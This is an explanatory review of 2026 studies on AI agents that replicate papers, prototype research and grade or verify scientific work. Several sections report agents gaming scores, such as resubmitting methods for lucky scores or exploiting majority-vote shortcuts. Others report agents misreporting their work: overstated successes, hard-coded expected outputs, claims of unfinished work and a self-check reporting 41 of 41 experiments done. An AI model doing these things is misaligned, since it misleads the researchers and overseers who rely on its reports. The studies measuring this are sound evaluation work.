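Some of the time was bound to go unused because allowances came in fixed steps of 8, 32 and 96 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI. The SharpZO experiment, for example, needs about four minutes but was allowed 8 hours. But the agents also used much less time than the experiments required. Salunkhe and colleagues estimate that running all 100 experiments once takes 1,154 hours, or about 4,600 hours for four agents. The agents used 1,888. On the 12 papers that need the most compute, the estimates average 54 hours per experiment, but the agents spent about 6 hours per attempt and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. The estimates are rough, but only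 a very large error could explain a gap of that size.

The most common mistake was to write the method, or part of it, without checking any of it against the paper's numbers. This happened in 63 of the 400 attempts, 38 of them on papers without code. In one case, MiniMax-M2.7 built its own version of a paper's baseline, the simple method that the new one is supposed to improve on. The paper reported 61.4% for this baseline, but the agent's version reached 54.2%. The agent printed both figures side by side but continued. Its version of the full method reached 40.8%, against a target of 65.9%.

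A careful researcher would have stopped at the baseline, since a component that already gives the wrong answer is unlikely to produce the right result later. When successful agents had to rebuild part of a method, they checked its output against a number in the paper before using computing time on it.

In another 46 attempts, the agent ran the wrong experiment. DeepSeek-V4-Flash once chose a different version of the target's method because it was "the cleanest to implement", and never measured the right one. Wrong experiments and unchecked code together account for 62 of the 132 attempts on papers without code.

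For seven papers, the files released with the model gave a different setting from the one in the paper. An agent could therefore download the official model, run it correctly and still measure something other than what the paper reports.

In 76 further attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but missed the target. Nobody has repeated these experiments by hand on the same machines, so the cause could be the agent, random variation or the original paper. The agents' own reports do not help much. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, of which the grader confirmed at most 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported only 19 and the grader credited it with 27.

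### Social science tables, cell by cell

Regression results can be compared more strictly than neural network results, because training a neural network involves chance. A regression on the same data should give exactly the published coefficient if the new program does what the original did.

Kohler and colleagues used 48 economics and political science papers whose results people had already reproduced with the original code. The agents had only the data, the blanked-out tables and a methods description that another language model had written from the paper. In earlier versions of the system, agents that could see the published results often copied them.

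The tables contained 14,214 numbers, including 5,149 regression coefficients. The agents filled in the same tables, so a program could compare each cell with the original without needing a language model to judge the match.

The best combination of model and scaffold was GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, which is open source. It matched the original's sign on 91% of the coefficients it produced, whereas always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. But it produced only 86% of the coefficients, so it got the sign right for about 78% of the full set. In a simpler scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, the same model got only 75% of its signs right, the lowest figure of any combination. In OpenCode, it made more than twice as many tool calls as the other agents.

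More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients were also within 1.96 standard errors of the original. This criterion is generous for a reimplementation, because a standard error describes how much an estimate would vary between samples, and here the sample is the same. If a paper reports a statistically significant effect of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.08, any value from about 0.04 to 0.36 meets the criterion. An agent could therefore meet it with an estimate of 0.05, which would not be statistically significant with the same standard error.

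Kohler and colleagues also graded every number, giving an A for a difference of up to 2% and a B for up to 20%, and averaged the grades for each paper. No agent averaged an A on more than about a fifth of the papers, or a B or better on more than 63%. The agents therefore usually recovered the direction of a finding, but much less often the whole set of results.

Repeated attempts also gave different answers. Claude Code and Codex each tried 20 of the papers three times. When Kohler and colleagues compared the same coefficient across two runs by the same agent, the values differed by more than 1.96 standard errors in 25% to 32% of cases. The data and instructions were identical, so the agent must have made different choices each time. This makes a single failed attempt weak evidence against a paper. Several independent attempts that agree with each other but not with the paper would be stronger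 evidence.

Another language model compared the agents' code with the original code to find the causes of the differences. It attributed the largest group to papers that described their own code incompletely or incorrectly, and the next largest to mistakes by the agents. People checked a sample of 49 attributions, confirming only 33 and remaining unsure about 10, so the ranking of causes could change. Still, the examples of undefined party codes show that some papers do omit necessary details. An agent that has only the paper must guess these details, and a better agent may just guess them more accurately.

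The results do not seem to come mainly from memory. Two agents did about equally well on five papers published before their training data ended and five published afterwards, though ten papers are too few to rule out a moderate effect of memory. The agents also wrote everything in Python, while the original code was mostly in Stata or R, so they could not simply have recited it.

### Training an agent to rebuild experiments

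All the agents so far were general-purpose models. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes Faraday, a model trained specifically for this work on tasks called Replica.

A Replica task starts with a paper from which software has removed one results figure. The agent has to run the experiment and draw the figure itself. It has one hour and a seventh of a data-centre GPU. Many of the original experiments need more time or computing power than that, so the agent often has to design a smaller version that tests the same claim. The 310 tasks come from 100 papers. The 242 tasks from machine learning papers were used for training, and the 68 from papers that apply AI to the sciences were kept for testing.

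Faraday is based on Qwen3.6-27B, which came third of four models in RECLAIM. It can delegate programming to Codex with GPT-5.5, a much larger model, and Faraday itself mainly decides what to do and checks the results.

Training needs a reward, but a scaled-down experiment has no exact number to match, so Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure. A second model, GPT-5.5, judged each attempt using the rubric and the original figure. It scored the attempt from 0 to 1 on how closely the figures matched, how well the result supported the paper's claim, whether the experiment tested that claim, how well the agent used its time and computing, and whether the agent acted honestly. The reward was the average of these five scores.

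The training method, a variant of GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. If four attempts score 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, training makes the choices in the last attempt more likely and those in the first less likely. The judge also estimated how much each step contributed, so that one bad decision did not count against an otherwise good attempt.

Faraday scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of machine learning tasks like those in its training. It did so on 60% of the science tasks, where its average score was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. Falck and colleagues also report that Faraday more often implemented the mechanism a paper described, while the larger models sometimes wrote the expected output directly into the code.

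Faraday had GPT-5.5 write its code, so its results don't show that a small model beat two large ones on its own. The original Qwen3.6-27B had the same tools, including GPT-5.5, so comparing Faraday with it is a fairer test of the training. Faraday scored higher, so the training did help. It is less certain how much it helped on unfamiliar material. Faraday's 60% win rate on 68 tasks is about 41 wins, and an even contest would give 34, plus or minus about four.

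A bigger problem is that a model assigned all these scores. The same kind of judge supplied both the training reward and the final scores, so Faraday may partly have learned to produce what this judge scores highly. Hiding the rubrics from Faraday makes that harder but does not prevent it, because Faraday can still learn from the reward which attempts score well. Falck and colleagues collected 117 rankings from 20 human researchers, who preferred Faraday's attempts in cases where the judge had also ranked Faraday ahead. This suggests that the judge's scores reflected real quality. But it does not show how often people would prefer Faraday overall, because that would also require rankings of cases where the judge preferred another model.

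### Testing a claim on new data

A reimplementation still uses the original data, but agents in ReplicatorBench must find new data. Nguyen and colleagues built the benchmark from 39 claims in the social and behavioural sciences and divided the work into three stages. Its 3,128 checkpoints, about 80 per claim, let an agent earn credit for a sound plan even if the final analysis fails.

Knowing the original result is less of a shortcut here, because new data should give a somewhat different number. But it could still influence the agent's choices. If three datasets are suitable, an agent that expects a positive effect might choose the one that shows it. Writing down the plan before the analysis, as ReplicatorBench requires, gives some protection, provided the agent has not already looked at the outcomes.

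This approach also requires that someone has already collected the right data. Large public surveys often provide it for questions about elections or wages. Such data rarely exists for an experiment in which people read a specially written text and then answered questions about it, so someone has to recruit new participants to repeat the experiment.

### Simulated respondents

The agent can instead have a language model play the participants. The agent writes several hundred short biographies, with details such as age and occupation. It gives the model one biography at a time, along with one version of the text, and records the answers. This takes minutes and needs no human volunteers, but the result is much harder to interpret.

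Suppose an experiment found that people were more willing to recycle, by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, after reading a leaflet signed by a neighbour than after reading the same leaflet signed by the council. Suppose also that this was a fluke and the signature has no effect. An agent repeats the study with 500 simulated respondents in each group and again finds a difference of 0.4.

The original paper may have been in the model's training data, in which case the model repeated the finding instead of testing it. Or the training data may not have included the paper but did include many texts claiming that personal appeals work, and the model answered accordingly. In both cases, the simulation and the original study agree but are wrong. A replication is supposed to catch this kind of error, but a model trained on the published literature is likely to repeat the literature's mistakes.

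Simulating more respondents gives a more precise estimate of the model's average answer, but it doesn't narrow the gap between the model's answers and people's. If answers vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the difference between groups falls from about 0.09 with 500 respondents per group to about 0.009 with 50,000. Statistical significance, which is part of ReplicatorBench's criterion for success, therefore means very little here, since almost any difference becomes significant if the agent generates enough respondents.

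Disagreement is also hard to interpret. The model might omit something that matters to real people, such as whether they like their neighbours, in which case the disagreement would not be evidence against the original finding.

It makes more sense to treat the simulation as a forecast of what people would do. A good forecast can help researchers find confusing questions before a real survey, or decide which of ten leaflets to test in an expensive trial. To test the forecasts, researchers would have to simulate experiments whose results nobody has published yet, and then run them with people. Some of those experiments should turn out to have no effect, because otherwise a model that always predicts the expected effect would look accurate.

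## Prototyping new research with agents

A prototype has no published result to match, so the agent has to choose an experiment that would answer the question and then judge what the outcome means.

Suppose the makers of the mushroom classifier wonder whether a second photograph, showing the gills, would make it more accurate. An agent builds a quick version and gets 78% right on 200 mushrooms, against 74% for the one-photograph version on a different 200. The standard error of the difference is about 4.3 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. A disappointing result would be just as ambiguous, because even if gill photographs add five points, a test of this size would show a statistically significant gain only about one time in five. The agent must still decide whether to drop the idea, change it or run a larger test.

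### What researchers delegate

Prototyping is a repeated cycle of proposing an experiment, coding it, running a small test, reading the result and revising the idea. Researchers can give some of these steps to agents and do the rest themselves. Epoch AI, a research group, divides the research work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5.

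Coding and running experiments are the easiest steps to hand over to agents. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts at choosing experiments. The models and experts both described their experiments in words, and Claude Opus 4.8 implemented them.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had people choose the problems, the rules and the tests for measuring progress, and left the rest of the research to agents. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) delegated more in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, giving agents a research question and a budget but no test for measuring progress.

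### Choosing experiments efficiently

TasteVal has eight tasks, which include selecting training data, fine-tuning models and making them resist hostile prompts. The model under test proposes an experiment, and a coding agent runs it on a single H100 chip and reports a score. The final score comes from separate test data that the model never sees. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computing.

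Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt as the standard. They then compared how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing and the model needed 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison is demanding because it sets the model's average over six runs per task against the best of several experts. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert.

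The compute multiplier is higher when a model reaches a good result quickly, but going far beyond the expert's score does not raise it. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, while their final score relative to the expert's has doubled only every 14.6 months.

The experts were better at telling a real improvement from chance. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it risked building on gains like the four points in the mushroom example.

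Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had invented anything new. Another model compared 540 of the submitted solutions, and about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs, with the literature and found no new components. Most solutions tuned a known recipe or combined known parts. The human experts invented nothing either. Of their solutions, 20% tuned a recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part. The lack of inventions may therefore be due to the tasks and the 40-hour limit as much as to the models.

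### Predicting results without running them

An agent that could predict an experiment's result would not need to use computing time to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their tasks, given the earlier experiments and scores from the same run. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation between runs makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors.

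Models rank untried experiments much more accurately when they are given records of past ones. For *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 such records from nine research settings and had models rank untried experiments by expected gain. They measured accuracy by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one. Across five settings, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records from the same setting. In one setting they compared 13 models, and the weakest model with records (0.64) slightly outperformed the strongest without them (0.62).

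Better rankings also led to better choices. When the model picked three experiments out of 16, the gain it lost by missing the best one was 58% smaller on average with the records than without them. In an eight-round search, the records increased the best improvement it found by 15.8%.

Records from other settings also helped, though less, and they can mislead. In one case, the records showed that a training algorithm called Muon usually improved results, so a simple statistical method predicted a gain from a variant of Muon. But the system already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Claude Opus 5, without any records, predicted almost exactly how much worse. Forecasts of this quality are useful for deciding which experiments to run first, but with a rank correlation of 0.77, many experiments are still ranked in the wrong order, so establishing a finding requires running the experiment.

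### Reducing faults that benchmarks can measure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to train bad behaviour out of small open-weight models. They chose ten alignment failures, which are ways that a model behaves contrary to its developers' intentions, such as deceiving people or agreeing with a user's false belief.

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature and a shared leaderboard, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code against the paper and the rules. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score from a separate program, posted it for the other agents, and began again.

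Each method's score was the geometric mean, across three to five benchmarks, of the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and perfect behaviour. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These are the study's most convincing results, because the agents could not have tuned their methods to a test they did not know about.

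The comparison with people is weaker. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea, which produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck in noisy scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

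*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an earlier Anthropic project in which people could revise their work. The problem was to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the weaker model, and 1 meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, although they worked 800 hours in total.

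The agents' ideas did not always work in new settings. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on mathematics and coding data. One worked on both, but the other failed on coding. One of the best ideas gave a gain of half a point when they tried it in Anthropic's production training system, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

Agents also looked for ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a question was often correct, which let them score well without using the weaker model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

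### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test agents on research that no benchmark can score. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent works on the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it cannot look up the answer. The paper's authors, who know the question thoroughly, then review the result as they would a conference submission.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tables, such as spreadsheets, is given data that no longer resemble the data it was built for. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and full web access.

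The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving the first a score of 2 out of 6 and the second a 1. They did not fault the engineering. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments without help. The authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones.

The agents ran into trouble when they tested those ideas. In the personas study, the agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other study, the agent tried six approaches in small tests and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It then argued that no detector of the intended kind could work, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". As the mushroom example shows, failure in a small test is weak evidence that an idea is wrong.

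While the agents worked, a second copy of the model repeatedly reviewed their drafts. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The instructions may also have contributed, since they required the agents to produce a paper and didn't let them report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

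Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second study with a different model and scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, but the results were little better. The agent found a more realistic dataset but again made no new contribution. It had the opposite budget problem, spending nearly all the money in just over two days, which left little for a proper test of its final idea.

### Papers that agents wrote themselves

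*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) gave agents more guidance. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. They wrote down the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents received these conditions along with the original paper, code and data, and each wrote one paper on every topic, for a total of 135.

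None of the papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 papers, the text did not match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the agent's own records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. A paper could have several of these defects. Only GPT-6 Astra (11 of its 15 papers), GPT-5.6 Sol (6) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4) produced papers that passed the integrity check.

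A single defect was enough for a paper to fail, but 104 papers would still fail if they only had to meet 90% of the integrity conditions. The defects need not be deliberate, because an agent that changes its code without updating the text also creates a mismatch. This may be why Kirgis and colleagues, who looked for deliberate deception, found no significant cases.

No paper met the full set of conditions, but this result is less informative because in 128 papers the agent had left out required files or records, such as a dated plan. Fewer papers, 83, missed the scientific targets. GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own. Scientists who read a sample agreed with its verdicts on whether the papers had achieved their aim, but the sample included none of GPT-6 Astra's papers, so it cannot rule out favouritism.

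Lee and colleagues read the working records behind 64 papers and found that the agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of its schedule. It then wrote a program to check that everything had run, but based it on the schedule instead of the plan, so the program reported 41 of 41 experiments complete.

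A twelve-week experiment led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall gave agents much more freedom. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 35 laboratories supplied topics, computers and budgets for 936 agents, which wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. Most of the studies were about small language models, so other agents could check a result by running code.

The agents often reported failure. Only 22.6% of the studies supported their main hypothesis. One agent withdrew its own paper after discovering that benchmark answers had leaked into its experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

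Agents were worse at interpreting failure. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. Agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case, they presented thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

The agents' studies contained few new ideas. In continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones, 20% of 125 agent studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. But the human papers had all been accepted by leading conferences, which favour new ideas, while the agents' studies had not gone through any such selection. In a separate comparison with 202 human preprints, two AI judges scored the agents only 0.39 points lower for novelty on a ten-point scale. Maier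 notes that the agents scored about two points higher on experimental rigour, though their overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory.

### How far a measurable score explains the results

Agents seem to do well when a score measures their progress and badly when none does. Differences between models cannot explain this pattern, because four of the studies used Claude Opus 4.8.

| Study | Feedback during the work | Result for Claude Opus 4.8 |
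|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Score after each experiment | 0.84 times as efficient as the best expert |
| Chen, Wen and Kirchner | Score after each method | Beat the best human idea on all seven failures compared |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Reviews of drafts by AI models | Authors rejected both papers |
| Lee and colleagues | The agent's own checks against written conditions | None of 15 papers passed the integrity check |

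The tasks also differed, since agents in the first two studies had to produce a solution that a program could score, while those in the last two had to write a whole paper, which gave them more chances to make mistakes.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of the score more directly by hiding it, and how it was calculated, on four of their tasks. The compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, but both were large and in the expected direction. The models could still make progress because they built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on training data it had set aside, and the results often predicted the hidden score poorly.

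A measurable target is not enough by itself. Many of the scientists' conditions in *Into the Unknown* were measurable, and the agents had them from the start. In one study, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that its method had missed a required target and performed worse than the existing method on all three materials used to test transfer, but it wrote the paper anyway. No outside program rejected the result, and the agent itself decided when the work was finished.

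Outside reviews with ratings did not make the agents in the shadow evaluations succeed either. To satisfy the reviewers, an agent would have had to choose better data or redesign the study, not just make a single change to the text or analysis. By contrast, the agents that reduced alignment failures could get a new score after about half an hour of training and improve it in small steps. The evidence therefore fits a narrower version of the hypothesis, that agents do well when they get an outside score quickly and can raise it through many small changes.

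Without such a score, people also find it harder to tell that an agent has failed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated research on hard-to-judge questions can contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations could recognise weak reasoning because they had spent months on the same questions. A researcher who delegates a question to save that time would find the same mistakes harder to see.

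## How automated replications are graded and checked

Agents now produce research faster than people can check it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) ran groups of agents on optimisation theory and physical science for a few weeks, and they estimate that fully reviewing the output would take them months. Most projects that test agents on replication therefore grade the work with a program or another language model, and then have to find out how often that grader is wrong.

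### Comparing numbers

When ordinary code checks an agent's numbers, the people who set the task decide how to round, how much difference to allow, and where the agent should save its answer. The code applies these rules the same way every time, however confident the agent's report sounds.

The rules themselves can be wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, a 2026 study of agents that revive old software, reports 28 defects in its own checking programs. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case. Some required scores were impossible to reach. One piece of work passed every check after the researchers renamed a single field in its output, without changing the calculation.

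Evaluators can test the checker by running a reference solution through it, which should get full marks. They can also compare several solutions that agents wrote separately. If these agree with each other but not with the official answer, the official answer may be wrong, although the agents may also have made the same mistake.

Accepting wrong work was rarer in that study, but it can do more damage when an agent can resubmit. If a checker accepts 2% of wrong answers at random, an agent that submits 50 wrong answers has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of getting at least one accepted.

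### Rubric trees

*PaperBench* grades replications with a tree-shaped rubric so that agents get credit for partial success. Grading by a single number would give no credit to an agent that did nearly everything right. The rubric divides the replication into broad parts, then into smaller ones, until a grader can mark each remaining item pass or fail. Every part has a weight, and its score is the weighted average of the scores below it.

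The small tree below, for the invented mushroom study, shows the grades for the agent that rewrote the code. That agent got 76.1% with standard training, against a published 76%, and 76.5% with the new method, against a published 79%.

| Part (weight) | Item (weight) | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Data (1) | Loads the right photographs (1) | Pass |
| Training (3) | Writes standard training correctly (1) | Pass |
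| Training (3) | Writes the new method correctly (2) | Pass |
| Training (3) | Runs both programs to the end (1) | Pass |
| Results (2) | Standard accuracy within one point of 76% (1) | Pass |
| Results (2) | New accuracy within one point of 79% (1) | Fail |
| Results (2) | Gain within one point of 3.0 (2) | Fail |

The agent scores 1 for data, 1 for training and 0.25 for results. Its total is (1 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / 6, or 75%, even though it did not reproduce the paper's only claim. An agent that wrote the same code but never ran it would still get 54%. If the results had a weight of 6 instead of 2, the two agents would score 55% and about 33%. Both sets of weights are defensible, so a rubric score is hard to interpret without the rubric.

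The tree also treats the published result as correct. In the mushroom study, that result was misleading because the original code trained for longer under the new method. The agent that rewrote the code to remove this advantage loses a quarter of the marks because its fairer result differs from the published one.

Averaging can also hide a serious fault. Falck and colleagues averaged five scores to train Faraday, and only one of them was for honesty. An attempt that scored 0.9 on the other four and zero on honesty would still average 0.72. Their judge has ten minutes to inspect each attempt and can rerun the agent's code. During training, it judges every attempt three times, which reduces random variation but not mistakes it makes every time.

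### Tracing each number to its run

RECLAIM grades honesty more strictly. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, reads the agent's transcript, logs and saved files and gives a score from 0 to 10, where 8 or more counts as a reproduction. If the auditor finds that the agent copied its number from the paper, typed it into the program as a constant, or measured something else instead, the scoring code sets the whole score to zero.

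To find such cases, the auditor looks up the run behind each reported number and checks that it used the right data at the right scale. If the logs leave doubt, the auditor writes its own program to recalculate the result from the saved outputs. For the satellite-image experiment, for instance, it could calculate the accuracy by comparing the classifier's saved answers with the correct labels. It never repeats the experiment, so it could miss false logs that are consistent with each other. Rerunning the submitted program in a clean environment, as *PAPERBENCHX* does, would protect better against this but use more computing.

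Salunkhe and colleagues checked the auditor against three human graders, who scored all 396 attempts that had started. A single grader scored each attempt without seeing the auditor's score. The human and auditor verdicts on whether the agent had reproduced the result agreed with an F1 of 0.82.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), and is low if either of them is low. Precision here is the share of the auditor's successes that the human grader also counted as successes, and recall is the share of the human grader's successes that the auditor also counted. The auditor credited 73 reproductions. If the human grader also credited 73, an F1 of 0.82 would mean that they agreed on about 60 and that each credited about 13 that the other rejected.

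The plain rate of agreement would have been misleading, because most attempts failed. If people credited 73 of the 396, a grader that rejected everything would agree with them 82% of the time, but its F1 would be zero. However, F1 doesn't show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient. A strict grader with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.72 has the same F1 as a lenient one with these figures reversed, but the strict grader would report about 55 successes and the lenient one about 96.

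*PaperBench*'s automated grader has an F1 of 0.83, similar to RECLAIM's 0.82, but *PaperBench*'s score is for single rubric items and RECLAIM's is for whole attempts. Only one person graded each attempt in RECLAIM, so it can't be known how often two people would have disagreed, and therefore how much better than 0.82 a grader could do.

### Reviewing a finished paper

A reviewer who sees only the finished paper cannot check the logs. In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) tested what such reviews miss. They condensed eight award-winning machine learning papers into short specifications that included the hypotheses, experimental design and main findings. Six automated research systems turned these into 45 manuscripts. Eight were too short to review, and an automated conference with three AI reviewers accepted ten of the other 37.

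Human researchers then wrote three reviews of each of the ten accepted papers. In 59% of the reviews, the reviewer reported fabricated or unsupported claims in the paper. Average ratings ranged from borderline reject to reject. The 59% is a share of reviews, so anywhere from six to ten papers could be affected.

The overall ratings from human and AI reviewers had a correlation of only 0.29, which was not statistically significant. The correlations were much higher for soundness (0.77) and for the importance of the contribution (0.84), though all these figures come from very few papers. The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. They also never saw the rejected papers, so the study cannot show whether the AI reviewers turned down good ones. Most of the research systems ran on models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini.

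The human reviewers probably missed some fabrication too. One of the systems, CycleResearcher, writes papers without running experiments, so any new experimental results in its papers must be invented. Yet only 33% of the reviews of its papers reported fabricated or unsupported claims, the lowest share for any system. A few of its papers may have had no results to invent, since some of the eight topics were theoretical, but a made-up table can also look just like a real one to a reader who has only the paper.

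Grades also depend heavily on the choice of reviewer. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 14% of one system's papers matched the human originals in quality when one model judged them, and 82% did when another model judged them. In another project they cite, AI reviewers gave generated papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while people gave the same papers 3.8.

### Planting errors to test a verifier

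A verifier has a narrower task than a reviewer because it only searches for errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) study how well verifiers find errors in economics. Their project had generated 1,000 papers on the effects of government policies, too many to check by hand.

To measure a verifier's recall, researchers need papers with known errors, so they usually plant some, for example by changing a sample size in the text but not in the table. *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a typical example from 2026, plants five errors of different types in each of 30 documents and records each error's location, original and altered text, severity and correct answer. The verifier then reads the altered document, and its recall is the share of planted errors that it reports.

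Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott built their test, CRED, around a list of the types of error that a policy study can contain. The main version has one error per paper. The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. About eighteen months later, by February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

Real papers are harder to check in at least one respect, because flawed papers often contain more than one error, and recall fell when a paper had multiple errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found that the verifiers' confidence scores were too unreliable for deciding when a human check was unnecessary.

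Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and nobody knows by how much. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a similar test with 100 errors planted in ten papers, calls this its most important limitation. Ideally, each type of planted error would count in proportion to how often it occurs in real papers. The same source reports that a University of Chicago group planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, and its best system found 71.6% of them. The 99% therefore applies to finding one error at a time, of the types in CRED, in one kind of economics paper.

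Precision has to be measured separately, because a paper contains its authors' own mistakes as well as the planted ones. In the test with 30 documents, a verifier's correct report of an original mistake counted as a false alarm. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, an earlier benchmark from 2025, has a similar problem because it calculates precision by counting a reported error as correct only if it matches one of 91 known errors in 83 papers.

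Alternatively, people can check what the verifier reports. *To Err Is Human* (2025) checked all 316 possible mistakes that its verifier reported in 60 published papers. It measured recall separately, using 90 errors planted in 15 altered papers. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also had an expert assess the reported errors, but these came from an older model, Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they selected it. The 99% recall and the precision result are therefore for different models.

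### Why high recall is not enough

A verifier with 99% recall can still be wrong about most of the papers it flags. How often it is wrong depends on its false alarm rate (the share of sound papers it flags by mistake) and on the share of all papers that are flawed.

Suppose the verifier wrongly flags 5% of sound papers, a figure invented for illustration. If 100 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error, it flags 99 of them and 45 of the 900 sound papers, so 69% of the flagged papers are flawed. If only ten of the 1,000 are flawed, it flags about ten flawed papers and 50 sound ones, so only 17% of the flagged papers are flawed.

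| Flawed papers per 1,000 | Flawed papers flagged | Sound papers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 842 | 834 | 8 | 99% |
| 100 | 99 | 45 | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 17% |

The top two rows resemble real cases. *The Economist*, as quoted by Cowen, reports that an AI verifier found severe errors in 842 of Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's 1,000 generated papers. In the magazine's own exercise, one in ten papers from leading economics journals had a grave error. The 842 includes any false alarms by the verifier. Still, the same tool could be very reliable on AI-written papers and much less reliable on published ones.

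Once recall is high, reducing false alarms helps more than raising recall further. If one paper in a hundred is flawed and the false alarm rate is 5%, raising recall from 83% to 99% increases the share of flags that are correct only from 14% to 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% then increases that share to 50%. A low false alarm rate is hard to achieve when a verifier checks for many kinds of error. If it makes 20 independent checks, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will flag 18% of sound papers.

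A clean result is much more informative, if the 99% recall holds for natural errors. If one paper in ten has a serious error, about one in 850 unflagged papers would contain one. If recall were 71.6%, about one in 31 would.

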